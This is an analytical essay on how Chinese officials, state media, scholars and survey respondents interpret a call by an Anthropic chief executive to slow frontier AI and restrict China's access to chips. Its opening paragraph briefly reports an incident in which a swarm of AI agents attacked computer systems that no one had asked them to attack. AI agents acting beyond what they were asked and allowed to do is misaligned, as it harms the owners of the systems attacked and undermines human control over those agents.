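On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei thought a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage.

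The plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check that it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, if they could find ways to verify it. Amodei wrote that pacing progress did not mean halting it and need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI".

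Amodei held that democracies can slow AI development only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so a larger lead would allow a longer slowdown (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He therefore asked Washington to bar sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machinery to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted tougher measures against distillation. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his claim that these steps together would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. Amodei warned that if China led, its projects would run the safety risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that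 even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call to slow down, and on 14 September a Reuters reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered in three sentences, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). He said that AI mattered to all humanity, that everyone should develop it openly, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper its governance. He did not mention containment, chips or Amodei.

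In Xinhua's Chinese report, Guo objects to spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事), which could easily mean talk of a Chinese threat. The English "fear-mongering" sounds more like a dismissal of warnings about AI itself, and some readers took it that way. A Fortune article that appeared in ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) cited the remark as evidence that Xi had rejected a slowdown.

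When asked the next day how China assessed the risks, Guo said that China took them seriously and that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI "from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, released the day before, and said no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He did not say in either answer whether AI development should slow down.

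Reports differ on whether the commerce ministry replied to the essay. Stan, citing the *Global Times*, reported that the ministry had called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), which summarizes the same coverage, describes the ministry as responding to American accusations of distillation. The foreign ministry's replies are therefore the safer guide to the official position.

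The *Global Times* was less restrained. Its report of 14 September counted twelve mentions of China in the essay and quoted Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, who found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. The report also said Amodei had described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) gives the fuller phrase, "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". The shortened quotation could lead readers to think Amodei had ranked China first in the world, when he had ranked it first among autocracies.

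Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported a broader charge. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, had rejected any moratorium on AI because the United States would lose its edge over China, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had also stressed staying ahead. Their position looked like the opposite of what Amodei wanted, but the article reported that Chinese experts saw one logic behind both, "containing China's AI development and preserving US technological hegemony".

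The newspaper presented the three experts' remarks as being about containment, but "containing" is Qi's word, and none of the experts uses it in the remarks quoted. They talked about nervousness, profit and projection. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a country finding it harder to stay ahead "want[s] everyone else to slow down", and predicted that no company would really slow down. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade thought the AI companies needed a face-saving excuse because their huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, of a trade research academy, said Americans assume that others "will do to them what they would do to others".

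### How well does the charge fit the proposal?

Amodei did propose to slow China's progress, as the *Global Times* said, and he was more explicit about it than any American rule on chips. His stated aim was to keep the American lead, but for the three to five years in question that would require much the same measures as blocking Chinese development. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* had taken a similar line, urging America and its allies "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up".

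The claim that slowing down and racing on amount to the same policy is much less convincing. Amodei and Johnson both wanted the United States to stay ahead, but they disagreed about what American companies should do, which was the subject of the American debate. Someone who cared only about containing China would hardly start by slowing American laboratories, since every month of restraint reduces their lead. Amodei saw the controls on China as a way to make that restraint possible. Qi's article does not mention this connection or the evaluators Anthropic had agreed to admit.

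If both speeding up and slowing down count as containment, it is hard to see what an American could propose that would not. Even an agreement with Beijing, which was Amodei's third step, faces a serious Chinese objection. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) reports that Xin Qiang of Fudan University warned that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages. A limit on the pace of AI development that binds both countries equally would keep the leading country ahead. This objection would hold even if Amodei's fears about AI were sincere, so it is a better argument than the claim that they are a pretext.

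Ma's prediction did not quite come true. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Research continued, but the company did slow down a little. Washington's record gave the sceptics more support. Nine weeks after the essay asked for action on remote access to chips, BIS issued a rule on it, while the limits on American laboratories remained voluntary. There is no evidence that the essay caused the rule. Still, a reader in Beijing could fairly say that the part of the plan aimed at China had become law, but not the part aimed at American companies.

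The Chinese experts also suspected a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open models. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, as saying that American companies were trying to turn themselves from "racers to rule-setters". The article noted that the essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and it listed the company's large contracts for computing power.

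Many Americans had similar doubts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war. The *Global Times* quoted other American critics at length. But protecting Anthropic's revenue is a different motive from a national strategy to hold China back, and it would be a reason to restrain American competitors too. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made that complaint when he called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets rules written in its own favour. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who had once worked with Amodei, combined the two motives, arguing that talk of a Chinese threat serves American geopolitics and also raises the value of American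 AI companies.

Chinese opposition to a slowdown does not depend on suspicion of the United States. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back, which would be a reason to reject a slowdown proposed by any country.

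### A grave harm that has failed

State media often claim in the same article that American containment is doing serious damage and that it does not work. The March 2025 column says every American move "aims to exclude China from the global technology system", and then that the blockades have failed and backfired. The July 2026 editorial says the restrictions "have failed to contain China's progress". Ma told the *Global Times* that China's progress "will not be constrained by the US". Yet the same newspaper calls American policy malicious interference in the world's technological development, and officials say it violates China's right to development.

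The March column partly avoids the contradiction by describing harm to global supply chains and to the United States, which is "shooting itself in the foot", rather than to China. It presents the blockade as a stimulus for China because it forces companies to do their own research. If that were the blockade's only effect on China, Beijing would have little reason to ask Washington to stop.

The claim of harm gives China a grievance that can justify retaliation and heavy spending on self-reliance. It also appeals to other countries, which have their own reasons to fear a divided supply chain. The claim of failure reassures Chinese readers and serves as a message to Washington that it is hurting itself for nothing. It may also attract foreign customers, who will be more willing to build on Chinese models if they think the supply is secure. The *Global Times* article of 18 September put Chinese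 models' share of downloads from Hugging Face at 41%, ahead of American models' share.

Both claims are most persuasive without much detail about how much damage the controls do. Evidence of serious harm would give Washington a reason to keep them, and evidence of no harm would leave China with nothing to complain about. State media instead offer evidence of how close Chinese AI has come to American AI. Qi cites the Stanford AI Index, which found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, but that figure cannot show how good the Chinese models would have been with more chips.

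The two claims are easiest to reconcile if the controls make Chinese AI slower and more expensive to develop without stopping it. The July editorial comes close to saying this when it describes Washington as facing a dilemma because "easing restrictions risks strengthening a competitor". Easing the restrictions could strengthen China only if they are holding it back now.

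## What do Chinese scholars argue, and where do they disagree?

Most Chinese scholars who write about American technology policy think Washington wants to slow China down, and many call this "containment" without arguing for the term. They disagree about what drives the policy, whether it could change, how much damage it does and how China should respond. In debating these questions, they provide much of the reasoning that the ministries leave out.

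Chinese analysts saw American policy as technological containment before the chip controls of October 2022. More than three years earlier, Segal (2019), an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, found they had little doubt that Washington aimed to slow China's rise in science and technology. He quoted Li Zheng of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank, who said that the United States saw technology as the "last barrier" against China's challenge. In March 2026, Zhao and Zheng (2026) called containing China's development "a central pillar of US strategy" in the opening paragraph of *Pressing forward*, an article for China Daily.

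### Cai Cuihong's three stages

Cai Cuihong is a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai and deputy director of its centre on AI governance. She gave one of the most detailed Chinese accounts of American policy in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Guancha.cn, a news site known for its nationalism. Cai divides the past decade of that policy into three stages, one for each administration.

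In Trump's first term, she says, Washington began to treat technological competition as a matter of national security. AI was only one of several strategic technologies, and the American AI Initiative of 2019, which funded research and opened up federal data, was not aimed specifically at China. Officials restricted particular firms and transactions by putting Huawei on the Entity List, screening investments and refusing licences. They were mainly concerned with who might obtain a given technology.

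Under Biden, the focus shifted to what limits a country's AI capability. The administration looked for control points along the whole chain that leads to a frontier model: chip design, manufacturing, software tools, high-bandwidth memory and training. It then wrote general rules for them. Biden's officials called this "small yard, high fence", meaning very strict controls on a small number of technologies. Cai objects that the yard kept growing as officials added controls on one part of the chain after another.

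Cai argues that Trump's second administration has gone on to compete over the global AI ecosystem, meaning the chips, models, software and standards that other countries build on. Her main evidence is the 2025 AI Action Plan, which proposes exporting the full set of American AI technologies and standards to allies and partners. She also finds that this administration leaves more to the president's discretion and is more willing to make deals, but she doesn't regard that as a relaxation of US policy.

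In her account, all three administrations have treated China, on national security grounds, as the most important competitor in AI and advanced computing. Since Biden, Washington has also paid close attention to what allies and third countries choose.

Cai's scheme works best as a record of what each administration added, because the older tools stayed in use. BIS added 65 more Chinese names to the Entity List in 2025. Three months after the interview, it issued a rule on remote access that again limits the computing power available for training. The first stage was also less piecemeal than Cai suggests. In 2020 BIS had already applied the foreign direct product rule, which covers factories abroad, to Huawei.

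"Containment" describes the control of inputs better than it describes the contest over the ecosystem. A US government that wants other countries to buy American chips and models is competing with Chinese companies for customers. Cai herself speaks mostly of restriction and competition.

She also predicted that Washington would not need to announce a ban on Chinese models, because procurement rules, the Entity List, legal liability and public pressure could make them too risky for American firms to use. The Department of Homeland Security took a step in that direction the next autumn. On 19 October it told agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built with them, from their computer systems, according to *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings*, a *Global Times* article by Hu and Liu (2026).

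### Is the American aim fixed?

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University attributes the rivalry to the distribution of power. In *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (Yan, 2026), which summarizes an argument from a new book, he argues that the closer two competitors come in military strength, the more each wants to increase its advantage. Yan expects the gap between China and the United States to narrow over the next decade, so he expects intense competition in 2035 whichever party governs in Washington, with AI as one of the main arenas.

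Little in Yan's mechanism depends on American character or on ideology, which he thinks leaders can use or ignore as it suits them. If China were the leading power, its government would presumably feel the same pressure, though Yan does not say outright that any leading power would treat a rising one as the United States treats China.

He is fairly relaxed about the consequences. He argues that rivals of similar strength tend to adopt similar strategies and so understand each other better, which makes war through misjudgement less likely. He expects American allies to lose interest in helping to contain China. He also thinks Washington and Beijing may agree on rules for advanced AI and then offer them to the rest of the world, much as the Americans and Soviets did with nuclear non-proliferation. He cites the Cold War, which he says was most dangerous in its early years, before the two sides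 were balanced. The war scare of 1983, when they were roughly balanced, fits this argument poorly.

Li Wei of Renmin University in Beijing gives the structural argument an economic basis. In a September 2025 speech, summarised in China Focus' *Managing Rivalry*, he said the contest was fundamentally about which country is the "world's factory". China overtook the United States in manufacturing in 2010. According to Li, losing that lead has weakened American innovation, arms production, public finances and the middle class, and American hegemony depends on regaining it. He regards the attempt to do so as one of Washington's most consistent strategies. If he is right, Chinese assurances about AI would make little difference, because AI is not the source of the quarrel.

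Wang Jisi of Peking University, one of China's most senior specialists on America, said at the University of Hong Kong in December 2025 that Trump's new National Security Strategy sounded less hostile to China, but that American policy was in essence "still one of containment", in economics as well as geopolitics, according to The Star's *Beyond bipolar* (2025). He based this judgement on the record of successive presidents, and thought Trump's approach was more consistent with Obama's and Biden's than many observers assumed.

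In the same conversation, Wang agreed that misperception was a key cause of tension. He said the two sides could eventually settle disagreements over facts, such as China's growth rate, but that disagreements over intentions were much harder to settle. "What you see as misperceptions may be seen by others as right perceptions," he said. His examples were two American books, by Michael Pillsbury and Rush Doshi, which argue that China has a long-term plan to displace the United States. "They will cite their evidence; we have our evidence," he said. Both writers know China well, so Wang doubted that more knowledge would produce more trust.

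The same difficulty applies to Wang's own verdict, since calling a policy containment is a claim about intentions. He didn't retract the verdict. He called perception a puzzle and still recommended more dialogue.

Da Wei, who directs the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua, goes further in dividing the blame between the two countries. In *America and China Can Have a Normal Relationship*, published in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, Da (2025) argues that relations soured because the old model of globalisation had become unsustainable, although strategists on each side tend to blame the other's hostility. China rose within a liberal order while keeping a political and economic model distinct from Western liberalism, and so "effectively stretched the liberal order to its breaking point". The United States failed to look after the people at home whom globalisation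 had hurt. On this account, some of the friction comes from how China developed, but Da presents it as a mismatch of systems and does not accuse Beijing of wrongdoing.

Da drew a practical conclusion that few Chinese scholars have stated so openly. He wrote that Beijing "could reconsider whether the United States is intent on thwarting China's rise", while Washington could reassess its belief that China wants to overthrow American leadership. The suggestion is cautious, since he does not say that the containment reading is wrong and pairs Beijing's concession with one from Washington.

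Eight weeks earlier, he had described how far Chinese opinion was from such a step. *Strategic Decoupling and Its Implications for US-China Relations* (Da, 2025) reported that many in China thought the United States was trying to obstruct "or at least delay" their country's development. He added that even the analysts who most favoured engagement no longer expected Washington to meaningfully change its strategic posture.

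Wu Xinbo, who heads Fudan's Center for American Studies, does see a change in American aims. In *Wu Xinbo Says We Are Witnessing Yet Another Turning Point* (2026), a translated interview published by Pekingnology, he says the mainstream American view formed in Trump's first term was that competition and containment could slow China's development. Some extreme hawks, he says, even hoped to push China down the Soviet Union's path. But China answered the tariffs of April 2025 in kind and restricted exports of rare earths, which many American production lines depend on. In Wu's account, more and more Americans then realised that China was difficult to "hold down", and their aims became more pragmatic because the old ones had failed.

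Wu's mechanism is plausible, but his evidence is thin, consisting largely of conversations with American scholars and Trump's remark on television that working with China was better than "just knocking them out". BIS made it easier to sell the H200 to China in January 2026, the month the interview appeared, but restricted remote access to chips in November. China may have used rare earths to win relief from tariffs without changing what Washington wants in AI. Wu himself says that competition remains the basic reality and that Washington is concentrating it on economics and technology.

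In September 2026 Da returned to *Foreign Affairs* with a more confident essay, *The Emerging U.S.-China Détente*. Da (2026) argued that "constructive relationship of strategic stability", the formula Xi and Trump had agreed in Beijing in May, was the first definition of the relationship in more than a decade that both leaderships broadly recognised. He also wrote that the two countries could avoid further deterioration and even cooperate more where their interests aligned. Ten weeks later Washington issued the rule on remote access. Xi and Trump still met in Shenzhen that week, so the rule alone does not refute Da, but it does show that strategic stability leaves room for new chip controls.

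Wang and Jiang (2026) are researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main research body for the social sciences. The abstract of their article, *特朗普 2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹*, describes Trump's second-term strategy as a continuation and upgrade of what came before, but more systematic, radical and indirect. They expect a long strategic stalemate that may settle into stability or lead to confrontation, depending largely on the choices both countries make. Their word for stalemate, 相持 (*xiangchi*), is Mao Zedong's term for the middle phase of a protracted war, when the weaker side can no longer be beaten quickly but cannot yet win.

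### Parties, companies and donors

Cai, Yan, Li and Wang all expect Washington's basic aim to stay much the same whichever party is in power. Cai, who gives the most detailed account of the parties' differences, sees them as agreeing on the need to compete but disagreeing about how to win. She told Guancha.cn that Republicans fear early regulation will make the United States lose to China. Democrats, she said, fear that unregulated AI will cause a public backlash, through lost jobs, discrimination or the misuse of personal data, and that this will eventually damage American competitiveness.

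American politics in late November 2026 partly supported her view. Democratic leaders promised to investigate Nvidia and the Trump administration over access to advanced chips, after Jensen Huang returned as the company's chief executive. Senators of both parties wanted to write tougher export controls into law. Hu and Liu cite unnamed "experts" for the view that the two parties differ in method but share the aim of limiting China's progress in advanced AI. The expert they do name, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, talked about what the investigation might cover and how long it might last. The episode also complicates the idea of a uniform policy, because the Democrats complained that Trump had been too willing to let China have chips.

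Xiao Qian, Da's deputy at Tsinghua, read the 2025 AI Action Plan similarly. In *Behind America's New AI Policy*, Xiao (2025) argues that Trump shared Biden's goal of maintaining American technological leadership and winning a global competition, but chose different means. The plan steers federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules, speeds up permits for data centres and power supply, and encourages hospitals, farms and government agencies to try AI first and work out the details later. Xiao calls the underlying idea "permissionless innovation", in which progress comes before precaution.

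Xiao attributes this choice to the "tech right", a movement of conservative Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors who favour free markets and dislike regulation. Several of them joined or advised the administration, and one, David Sacks, played a central part in drafting the plan. Xiao explains American AI policy mostly through domestic politics. The essay hardly mentions China or the plan's proposals for stricter enforcement of export controls. The aim of keeping the lead, mainly by building faster at home, is very different from the containment that Zhao and Zheng describe.

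Other scholars use the same movement to explain the restrictions on China. *Rise of "Silicon Valley Right" Reshaping Tech Landscape* (Zhang, 2026) describes a "tech-political complex" that joins Silicon Valley to the Trump administration and pushes for deregulation, closer ties between the military and civilian industry, and technological blockades against China. Zhang Monan works at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a Beijing think tank. According to a summary in China-US Focus, a website that publishes Chinese and American commentators, Han Liqun of CICIR wrote in August 2025 that technology and capital had gone from lobbying Washington to reshaping it.

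Di Dongsheng of Renmin University argues in *China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay, that technology investors such as Peter Thiel have displaced Wall Street as Trump's main financiers. He says many Americans expect AI to reach a "singularity", a point after which it improves itself and surpasses human experts in every field. He says they fear that China will get there first and hope to win the whole rivalry by getting there themselves. Di thought this moment might never come and that the American AI boom was a bubble like the one in internet shares around 2000. He was writing a year before Amodei reported that AI systems were speeding up their own development, so his doubts about the technology are the most dated part of the essay. His point about American motives doesn't depend on those doubts, since people act on what they expect.

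Some outside evidence supports the domestic reading. In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, Capelouto (2026) called China an "all-purpose bogeyman" in American arguments against slowing AI down. He cited a *Wired* report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat.

Commercial motives alone cannot explain the controls, because the American companies Cai compares want different things. Nvidia would restrict only the most advanced chips and keep selling the rest, since Chinese customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will help build up a Chinese rival. Anthropic supports strict controls. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that a ban on Chinese models would do little for American competitiveness. Industry money therefore supports conflicting policies in Washington, which doesn't explain why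 the controls have mostly expanded at the expense of Nvidia, the most valuable chip company. Cai attributes the expansion to a consensus, shared by all these companies, that China is the main competitor.

### Do the controls hurt or help China?

State media tend to present it as equally certain that containment does damage and that it fails. Scholars are more willing to choose between these claims or to say what the answer depends on.

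In his speech, Li Wei said that American technological restrictions were impeding China's industrial upgrading, and gave the late deliveries of the C919, a Chinese airliner, as a visible example. He also said that chip companies faced "even sharper headwinds" and that Chinese AI raised only a tenth as much money as American AI. Cai cites the Stanford AI Index, which put private American investment in AI in 2025 at about 23 times China's, but she adds that the comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out Chinese government funds. Neither figure isolates the effect of American policy, because the United States has long had much more venture capital.

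Da reported the opposite view in his commentary on decoupling. When the tariffs and technology restrictions began, some people in China feared that development would stall. By 2025 many regarded American pressure as "an unexpected blessing that spurred indigenous innovation" and thought China's difficulties came more from its own policies than from that pressure. Da shares some of this confidence, but he warns that, historically, the weaker side in a great-power rivalry can be undone by its own fear, which distorts its policies, and not necessarily by pressure from the stronger side.

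Guancha.cn asked Cai whether further restrictions might make China's AI industry stronger. Although the question invited a more patriotic answer, she replied that pressure can force progress but does not do so automatically. She expects costs to rise in the short term. In the medium term companies have a reason to find substitutes, and in the long term the technology may develop around different suppliers and standards. China's capability might take a large step forward only after that. If Chinese firms merely duplicate one another's work or settle for inferior substitutes, she says, outside pressure "may instead entrench the technology gap".

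She applied the same caution to Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that had alarmed Washington that summer. She said it showed that years of chip restrictions had failed to keep Chinese models away from the frontier, but pointed out that Moonshot acknowledged in its own technical report that K3 was still behind the strongest closed American models. The Chinese weaknesses she lists are advanced chips, including their manufacture, memory, packaging and software; poorly standardised data; a shortage of top specialists; unreliable applications; and foreign users who do not trust Chinese products with their data.

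Cai thinks the greatest risk to Washington from its own policy is that it could change the kind of race. At present, China is catching up with closed American models. More restrictions could drive developers everywhere towards open models, where China is already strong.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied GitHub, the website where programmers share code. They counted how often developers "forked" projects related to language models, which means copying a project to change it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited computing power. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need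 less computing power, such as compressing models or retraining only a small part of them.

These results fit Cai's middle stage, in which constraint gives people a reason to look for substitutes. But Jin and colleagues report only an association, which doesn't establish that the controls caused the change. Beijing had promoted open-source software since at least 2015, well before the chip controls, so some of the growth would have come anyway. Forks also measure activity rather than capability. The study finds that the controls also raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, so it doesn't support the idea that they were good for China overall.

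### What should China do?

Chinese scholars disagree more about how to respond to Washington than about whether it practises containment, and those who agree that it does can still give opposite advice. Reactions were divided in July 2025, when the White House allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 in China again. Da describes companies that relied on American chips as pleased. Others argued that Washington was trying to make China dependent again and that China should refuse the chips and continue with its own.

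Li Wei argues that China should respond to containment by opening its economy further. He believes that Washington wants to reduce China to a closed economy dependent on its domestic market, because that would raise the cost of its development. If China shut itself off in the name of self-reliance, it would help Washington achieve that aim. His proposals, as recorded by China Focus, include faster trade negotiations and lower barriers even without concessions in return. He cites Britain as a precedent, since it dropped its tariffs on grain in 1846 and went on to its greatest prosperity.

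Di also wants China to reach outwards, but more aggressively. He borrows Mao's phrase about encircling the cities from the countryside to argue that China should first win over developing countries with cheap, open models and only then challenge the United States in richer markets. He recommends subsidies, finance and "diplomatic pressure", and would accept losses at first in a contest he compares to grabbing land. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, observes in her introduction to the translation that Di worries about an American AI bubble and much less about a possible Chinese one.

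Cai supports open models but opposes a rush to capture foreign markets with them. She argues that China should be one of several suppliers to countries such as France and Japan, rather than replace their dependence on the United States with dependence on China. She also wants "tiered openness", in which Chinese companies share some technologies and protect others. Her disagreement with Di matters for the charge of containment because, if China followed Di's advice, American officials could describe their own export drive as a defence against China's.

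Wu favours a settlement between the two countries. In *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China* (Foreign Affairs, 31 December 2025), he argued that it would secure China's continued access to American markets, capital and technology, which he called key to its growth. His argument is hard to reconcile with the view that self-reliance has made American technology unnecessary.

Xiao has written the most about how the two countries could still cooperate on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, says that China "widely perceives" an intention to contain it behind American talk of security, and thinks it unrealistic to expect strategic trust. Xiao attributes part of the problem to different understandings of trust. Western governments often expect rules and inspections to build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a condition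 for starting cooperation. Xiao therefore proposes cooperation that requires very little trust, such as sharing information about accidents and maintaining crisis communication lines. Zhao (2026), in *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*, likewise recommends "gradual, pragmatic, and modular dialogue". Cai would add a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. None of them expects Washington to lift the chip controls in return.

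### The limits of open disagreement

All these scholars work under a government that punishes some kinds of dissent. Chinese universities have Communist Party committees that supervise teaching and appointments, and censors can remove an article at any time. Xu Zhangrun, a law professor at Tsinghua, published an essay in 2018 attacking Xi's concentration of power. The university suspended him in 2019 and dismissed him in 2020, after police had detained him. Scholars have more room to dissent on foreign policy, but there are still limits. In 2022 the Shanghai scholar Hu Wei argued that China should break with Vladimir Putin over Ukraine, and the authorities blocked the American-run website that had published him.

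Chinese scholars mostly stay within the limits on what they can say without being told to. Yan, for example, considers whether Trump might try to remain in power after his term, but in his forecast for 2035 he doesn't discuss who will be leading China.

Some of them are also close to the state. CICIR, where Li Zheng and Han Liqun work, functions as a research arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, according to the American defence website War on the Rocks. Di has frequent exchanges with officials of the foreign ministry and the state planning agency, according to the notes to his translated essay. The magazine that interviewed Wu belongs to a publishing house under the foreign ministry. Semafor's *Prominent Chinese scholar signals optimism over Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that a former head of China analysis at the CIA suggested Beijing had probably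 approved Da's essay on détente before it appeared. If so, the essay is better evidence of what the leadership wanted Americans to hear that month than of Da's independent conclusions.

Wu also changed his emphasis with his audience. He stressed to Chinese readers that China had won American pragmatism "through struggle", and at almost the same time he stressed to Americans what both sides would gain from a deal. Editors can change the emphasis too. The English summary of Li Wei's speech has "Managing Rivalry" and "Coexistence" in its title, but the original title was *How Should China Respond to U.S. Containment?* Readers of English also depend on what newsletters translate and whom *Foreign Affairs* invites, and these selections favour senior scholars at a few universities in Beijing and Shanghai.

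For these reasons, the broad agreement that Washington wants to hold China back is weaker evidence than it looks. A scholar who doubted it would have little to gain by saying so. The disagreements are more informative, because no official line required Cai to say that pressure might entrench China's backwardness, or Da to suggest that Beijing might reconsider its view of American motives.

Cai reports fairly that the Pentagon worries about technology reaching the Chinese military. But neither she nor Xiao, Yan, Wang, Da, Wu, Li or Di argues in these texts that some of the chip controls are a reasonable response to that worry. Chinese scholars may all reject the argument, or some may accept it without saying so, and their published work doesn't show which.

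## Do Chinese leaders and the Chinese public believe it?

The charge of containment may be a sincere belief, useful rhetoric or both. People who sincerely believed it would say the same in private as in public, accept losses to escape the danger, and keep accepting them even when relations with Washington improved. If it were only rhetoric, Chinese leaders would adjust it to suit negotiations and give up nothing valuable because of it. A mix of the two looks much like sincere belief from outside, because a government convinced that a rival wants to hold it back can still choose when to say so.

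Xi's public language has followed the state of relations with Washington, so its tone is at least partly tactical, but that doesn't show whether he believes the containment charge. The Politburo does not publish its discussions, and outsiders seldom learn how its members talk about American motives. The best available evidence is opinion surveys for the public and, for the leaders, decisions that required China to give something up.

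### What Chinese respondents say

The survey closest to this question is *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2024), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Da Wei and Xiao Qian work. In April 2024 the centre asked 2,662 adults online which of five statements about American strategy they agreed with, allowing more than one answer. Of these, 87.6% chose "The U.S. is trying to contain China's development". Over 40% thought Washington was attempting "peaceful evolution", the Communist Party's term for undermining its rule without war. Only 8% chose healthy competition and 6% cooperation.

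None of the five statements gave the reason American officials give, protecting US national security, so a respondent who thought Washington was acting out of military fear had no obvious answer to choose. The question also did not mention chips or AI. In English, the centre describes the same result as "contain" in one place and "suppress" in another, so the translation doesn't show how strong an accusation respondents had in mind.

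The Center for International Security and Strategy asked again in July and September 2025 and received 2,000 valid responses. Its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) reports that 78.84% agreed that the United States was "attempting to contain China's development and rise". The fall of almost nine points may not reflect a real change of opinion, because the researchers gave some respondents positive, negative or neutral news reports to read before the questions about America. The published figure combines all the groups.

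The Carter Center, an American non-profit, and Emory University asked more broadly whether the United States threatened China's national security. The Center's *Threat and Opportunity* reports that 61% of 1,428 respondents agreed in July and August 2025, and 73% of 2,506 agreed between late October and 1 January 2026. The researchers used the first wave as a pilot to refine their questions, so this rise is also uncertain. If it is real, the timing is odd, because the second wave coincided with a Trump–Xi summit and Trump's decision to allow H200 sales. Among those who saw a threat, 83% were worried about Taiwan and 80% about American economic influence. Yet 68% of respondents also saw a common interest in technological innovation.

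A telephone poll found similar views. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports that 83% of 1,002 adults interviewed between 25 April and 16 June 2025 said the United States was not a friend to China. The share who called it a friend was 13% before the two governments announced a tariff truce on 12 May and 20% afterwards.

Chinese suspicion of the United States predates the chip controls, though the controls may have deepened it. In spring 2016 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,154 people in China, many of whom regarded the United States as a top threat, according to The Recorder's *Many in China see the U.S. as a top threat* (2016).

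Technology matters to respondents, though it isn't their main concern. In the Tsinghua centre's 2025 survey, "technological blockade and decoupling" ranked third among 17 threats to China, just above the situation in the Taiwan Strait. But when asked what most affected relations with Washington, only 7.65% chose technological competition, while 51.95% chose economic and trade interests.

### The limits of polling in China

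Xi himself has said that the United States is trying to contain China, so Chinese respondents know that agreeing is safe. Self-censorship probably raises the share who agree, though nobody knows by how much. Kafura and colleagues list self-censorship among the difficulties of polling in China, along with a closed media environment and the problem of finding a representative sample.

The 2024 Tsinghua sample illustrates the last problem. About 85% of respondents had at least a college education, compared with roughly 15% of the population in the 2020 census, and 21% were Communist Party members, about three times the national share. The centre also has a stake in how foreigners see China, since one of its stated aims is to explain and spread Chinese policy positions. Online and telephone surveys by different organisations all found strong distrust of Washington, so the result is unlikely to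 be a quirk of one sample, although all the respondents live under the same censorship.

Sincere beliefs can still come from state media. In the 2025 Tsinghua survey, 80.55% of respondents said they learned about other countries from news reports. An experiment in the survey also showed that news easily affects feelings towards America. Respondents who read nothing beforehand rated the United States at 40.67 out of 100. Negative reports lowered the rating to 35.27, and positive ones raised it to 48.05. Neutral reports raised it slightly more, to 49.82, perhaps because the news respondents usually see is harsher than neutral.

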